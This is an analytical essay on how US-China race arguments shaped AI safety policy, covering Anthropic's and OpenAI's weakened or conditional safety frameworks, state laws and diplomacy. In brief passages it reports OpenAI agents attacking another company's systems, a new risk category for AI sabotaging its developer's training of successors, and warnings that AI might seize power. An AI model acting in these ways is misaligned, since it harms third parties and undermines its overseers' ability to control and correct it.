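People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have generally trusted Anthropic more than its competitors. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post written after the order, describes Anthropic as the laboratory widely seen to care most about safety and the long-term future, and therefore treats its lead in capabilities as very good news. The post also presents the company's loud warnings about Mythos as a sacrifice, since they invited the government's attention, and says that strict limits on Fable 5 cost the company money. LeCun considered the same behaviour fearmongering. The post shows that the order could make supporters more loyal, but not how many people in the community agree with it.

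Anthropic had given the same community a separate reason for doubt in February. On the 24th, the day Amodei met Hegseth, it released a weaker version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause training whenever a model's abilities reached predefined danger thresholds. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the change to remain competitive and cited a policy environment that now put AI competitiveness first.

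People who trusted Anthropic less by the summer may have been reacting to that change, to its Gulf investors, or to *2028*, and the public evidence does not show which. Anthropic's critics within effective altruism offer some indication, since they complain more about broken safety promises than about China.

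## What the advocacy has done to safety policy

The complaints about Anthropic's safety promises and its campaign on China may be connected. Politicians who believe that America must stay ahead of China have a reason to vote against safety rules. A company that expects no such rules then has a reason to drop safety promises that its competitors never made. If Anthropic helped spread the belief that America must stay ahead, it may have unintentionally weakened safety policy.

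### The race as a case against regulation

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation before Anthropic existed. In 2018, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024, opponents made the same argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

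The effect of this warning is unclear. The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of how people used them.

The argument had more influence in Washington. In its March 2025 comments to the White House, which mention China more than 30 times, OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of state rules could undermine America's lead, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. That May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said America would lose the race without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

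Three months later, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future. According to Transformer, the fund raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry and fight policies it believes would help China overtake America in AI. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements with a similar message.

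Some witnesses at congressional hearings have also presented regulation as unpatriotic. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most of the witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach found that they used their account of AI's future to portray other approaches to governing AI as anything from infeasible to "anti-American".

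Nvidia and David Sacks, the White House adviser, use the same rivalry with China to argue for selling chips widely. Sacks thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, and he defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". This view makes most sense if no decisive breakthrough is close, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Anthropic and the administration therefore both want America to win, but they disagree about what winning means.

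Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks it depends on three assumptions, all of them wrong:

- **Deregulation produces a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
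- **Safety rules slow innovation a great deal.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment.
- **The extra speed makes a country safer.** Abiri replies that unregulated development also gives adversaries better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes it more likely that companies will deploy systems nobody can control.

The reply about innovation has the weakest support. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, and redesigning a car engine is not much like holding back a finished AI model until testers approve it. Light rules seem to put little burden on developers, judging by Ben Buchanan's account of Biden's reporting order, but mandatory testing would burden them more.

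Abiri's point about short-lived leads is stronger, but it also counts against Anthropic. If Chinese developers can close most of a gap in a year, chip controls may not delay them much either. Anthropic would answer that the gap closed partly because of smuggling and distillation, which it wants the government to stop.

### What safety groups added to the argument

Abiri includes Anthropic among the companies that spread this way of thinking. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values", and Abiri thinks such language encourages acceleration instead of regulation. Abiri also quotes Anthropic's March 2025 request to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". That quotation is misleading without its context, because Anthropic meant barriers that slowed federal agencies' own use of AI. Anthropic's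 first request in the same document was for government testing of AI models.

People who cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate must believe both that staying ahead matters enormously and that safety rules would use up too much of the lead. Anthropic holds only the first belief. It supported California's SB 53 in 2025, and Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. Amodei had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, but he attributes them to the danger of writing rules before anyone knew what form the risks would take, not to competition with China.

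Opponents of regulation also seem not to have needed Anthropic's help. Zuckerberg made the argument three years before the company was founded, and the administration that revoked Biden's safety order includes advisers who doubt that AGI is near. Those advisers are very unlikely to have got their case from safety groups, whose version depends on AGI being close.

Even so, Anthropic's geopolitical argument has made it harder for the company to argue for regulation. Anthropic tells legislators that a lead of a year or two could decide which governments set the rules for AI. A legislator who believes this can reasonably ask why American companies should spend any of that time on safety tests. Anthropic can answer that tighter chip controls would add more time to the lead than the tests would take, but this works only if Congress adopts both policies. By early December 2026, the chip measures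 were in the text of the annual defence bill, but Congress had passed no law requiring safety tests before release.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) make a different accusation, that AI safety organisations have helped to lower the standard for what counts as safe. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed methods for measuring technological risk during the Cold War. He held that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He did not argue that America should do without such limits because it was competing with the Soviet Union.

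No government has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and safety organisations have therefore set their own, and have used the supposed arms race and "speculative" existential risks to justify putting unreliable systems into military use. They call this "safety revisionism" because its supporters borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without keeping the standards behind them. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that this leaves life-or-death decisions to people "with little public accountability".

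The accusation is too broad. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want to slow development, not speed up military use of AI. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare because it was not reliable enough, which is the kind of engineering judgement Khlaaf and West want. But they are right that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now say that how much they accept depends partly on what their competitors do.

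### Safety promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

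Fortune (2025) reported that critics including Max Tegmark objected to the clause. The conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. One condition also becomes easier to meet the worse a competitor behaves, because a second dangerous model adds less to the overall risk when one is already on the market. If every company had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the most careless developer.

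In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had previously described as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new version removed that language and divided the safeguards into those Anthropic will adopt regardless of what others do and those it recommends for the whole industry.

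Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and one company could not easily meet the strictest requirements alone. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself emphasises the problem of acting alone, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

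The old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces its escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

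Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since doing so could trigger a pause. They still worry that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", and that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

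| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Competitors' behaviour can change the risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause and makes stronger safeguards conditional on others | Unclear tests, lack of regulation, and the cost of acting alone |
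| April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause even where its policy does not require it | Clarification |
| August 2026 | OpenAI begins rewriting its framework and adds costly monitoring | A new model came close to a critical threshold for hacking |

OpenAI's change in August went in the opposite direction from its change in 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. A company that cared only about keeping up with its competitors would be unlikely to accept this cost voluntarily, but OpenAI accepted it after its own agents had attacked another company's systems, when doing nothing would also have been expensive. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI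 preparedness team*).

Neither company named China when it explained why its promises depend on competitors. Their closest competitors are American, so they would face much of the same pressure even if China had no AI industry. Geopolitics contributed indirectly, through the lack of regulation. In its February post, Anthropic complained that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". A rule binding every American developer would have removed much of the pressure Anthropic described, but opponents had used the race with China to argue against such rules.

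Anthropic's changes fit awkwardly with its warnings about China. Before February, it said it would eventually meet RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop foreign states from stealing a model, on its own. It now lists that standard only among its recommendations for the industry. In May 2025, it had already excluded employees working for a foreign state from the threats its existing security standard had to cover. It explained that the models of the time were dangerous mainly because many people might misuse them, not because someone might steal them. That may have been true for biological weapons, but a company that fears the Chinese state getting advanced AI has a strong reason to protect its models from Chinese spies.

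In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors near that level have contained the risk and it has not.

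A larger American lead over China would not trigger the first promise while OpenAI or Google was close behind Anthropic, but it could make the second easier to trigger. If Chinese laboratories were far behind, the competitors that had to be safe might all be American, and the US government could require them to be safe. The chip controls could therefore help Anthropic's safety policy work, but only if the government also regulated American AI companies.

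### Loss of control in Amodei's June essay

Geopolitics could also displace safety by taking up more of the attention politicians give to AI. Amodei's June 2026 essay offers some evidence, because he wrote it to tell governments what to do. One of its five main sections covers regulation and public safety, and another covers leadership by democracies. Each is roughly 750 words long.

Loss of control gets much less space than either. Amodei wants mandatory testing for it, as well as for cyberattacks, biological weapons, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. But he refers directly to loss of control only about four times in the main text, never at length, and does not explain how an AI system might escape control. He also does not ask governments to pay for alignment research. He is far more vivid on geopolitics, describing a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that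 assigns 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He follows this with a six-part programme for the democratic coalition.

Amodei would probably reject the idea that geopolitics and safety are competing subjects. He lists chip export controls alongside transparency laws as measures that "safety advocates (including Anthropic)" have supported to keep options open. He also wants coalition members to coordinate their rules on loss of control. If he is right that export controls give safety researchers more time, some of what he writes about geopolitics is also about safety. But a legislator who read only this essay would learn much more about how China might use powerful AI than about what AI might do on its own.

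Some of Anthropic's publications do not have this imbalance. According to Semafor, Amodei warned in his January 2026 essay that AI might seize power and that autocracies might use it for repression. In February, Anthropic added a separate category to its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI systems that might sabotage the company's own work, for example by manipulating how it trains their successors. By September, Amodei was arguing that the whole industry should slow down because alignment was not keeping pace.

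The essay therefore shows what Amodei thought politicians most needed to hear in June, not how Anthropic divides its research budget. He had a recent reason to emphasise national power, since Mythos had shown how useful advanced AI could be for hacking. Evidence that geopolitics had displaced safety research would have to come from staff numbers or spending.

### Talks with China

Chip controls have made it harder for the US and China to cooperate on safety, though they have not prevented talks. In July 2023, nine months after the first large set of controls, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was pursuing "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development, as Abiri recounts. American and Chinese officials nonetheless met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions.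 That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Official contact between America and China has been uncertain under Donald Trump. In spring 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering formal talks on AI, with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading the American side. Around the same time Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, appeared on a panel in Washington with two Chinese scientists and called for more cooperation. The head of the American Edge Project accused legislators like Sanders of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than America set the global standard.

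Bessent's remark left little for the Chinese to negotiate about, but he was also the official who might have led the talks, and governments often negotiate with rivals they denounce in public. When Chinese officials discussed AI in July, they reportedly defended distillation, the practice Anthropic had complained about in February. American companies' commercial and security grievances had therefore reached the agenda, where they take up time that could be spent discussing loss of control.

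Politicians in Beijing are similarly tempted to relax rules to compete. Abiri notes that China dropped a proposed licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, and that Xi has called for China to occupy the "high ground" in the technology. The government relaxed its rules only partly, keeping its security assessments and political controls. But each side can point to the other's ambitions to oppose stricter rules at home.

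Chip controls do the most specific harm to verification. As Ding warned, they push Chinese developers away from American chips that could carry built-in checks, and they also encourage smuggling. If Nvidia sold its chips openly in China, an inspector trying to measure the country's computing power could start from the company's records, but smugglers hide their shipments and the buyers have a reason to hide the data centres.

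The controls also help verification in some ways. They limit China's total supply of advanced chips, which leaves fewer to count, and the location tracking in the Chip Security Act could be used to check compliance with an international agreement. But China would first have to trust the tracking, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, after American legislators had proposed tracking chips. China would be more likely to trust a method that both governments helped to design than one Washington had introduced to enforce an embargo.

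### What safety policy has gained

Anthropic's security work has given it regular contact with officials, some of whom now get early access to its models. This contact may have been meant to help Anthropic win support for safety rules, but in February 2026, after more than a year of lobbying on chips, the company admitted that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

The White House order of 2 June on voluntary review was a small step forward. Amodei welcomed it and the following week called for mandatory tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his proposals as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. They partly answered Williams and Freund, who had argued in March that if Anthropic really thought one company could not act alone, it should press harder for regulation.

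States have done more on AI safety than Congress. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Anthropic supported all three. These laws mostly require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they have changed what companies publish. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the California law and the EU's code of practice for AI models.

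OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Hugging Face breach a month earlier probably did more to change OpenAI's position than anyone's views on China did. The state laws are also poor evidence that geopolitical advocacy helps safety, because they passed while opponents were citing the race with China as an argument against them.

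A bill from July 2026 is better evidence. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that AI laboratories could share information about threats. Banks also leads the campaign for the AI OVERWATCH Act, so he was supporting Anthropic's position on chips while helping to remove an obstacle to cooperation between laboratories. The exemption could help laboratories warn each other about dangerous models, but it could also help them fight distillation, which would benefit their businesses whether or not it made AI safer.

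Amodei published his proposal for pacing AI development on 12 September, and nine days later OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership. Mills reports that critics saw both partly as attempts to protect large developers from smaller rivals.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. The first check would be on how well people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggested judging when a model had reached a limit by combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests.

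OpenAI argued, as Anthropic had in February, that a laboratory that holds back alone falls behind its competitors. But OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. A company can therefore pause for eleven days without losing its place at the frontier, though this is little evidence of whether it could pause for a year.

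The proposal is close to what safety advocates asked for when they first warned about races, because it would make several competitors slow down together. But OpenAI has not said exactly where the first limit would be or what a laboratory would have to do to pass the check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) points out that the proposal also does not specify who would verify that a laboratory can spot risky behaviour while a system is running. An American regulator could do that for American companies, but Chinese laboratories would need a separate arrangement, and their government has so far treated American calls for a slower pace as a tactic.
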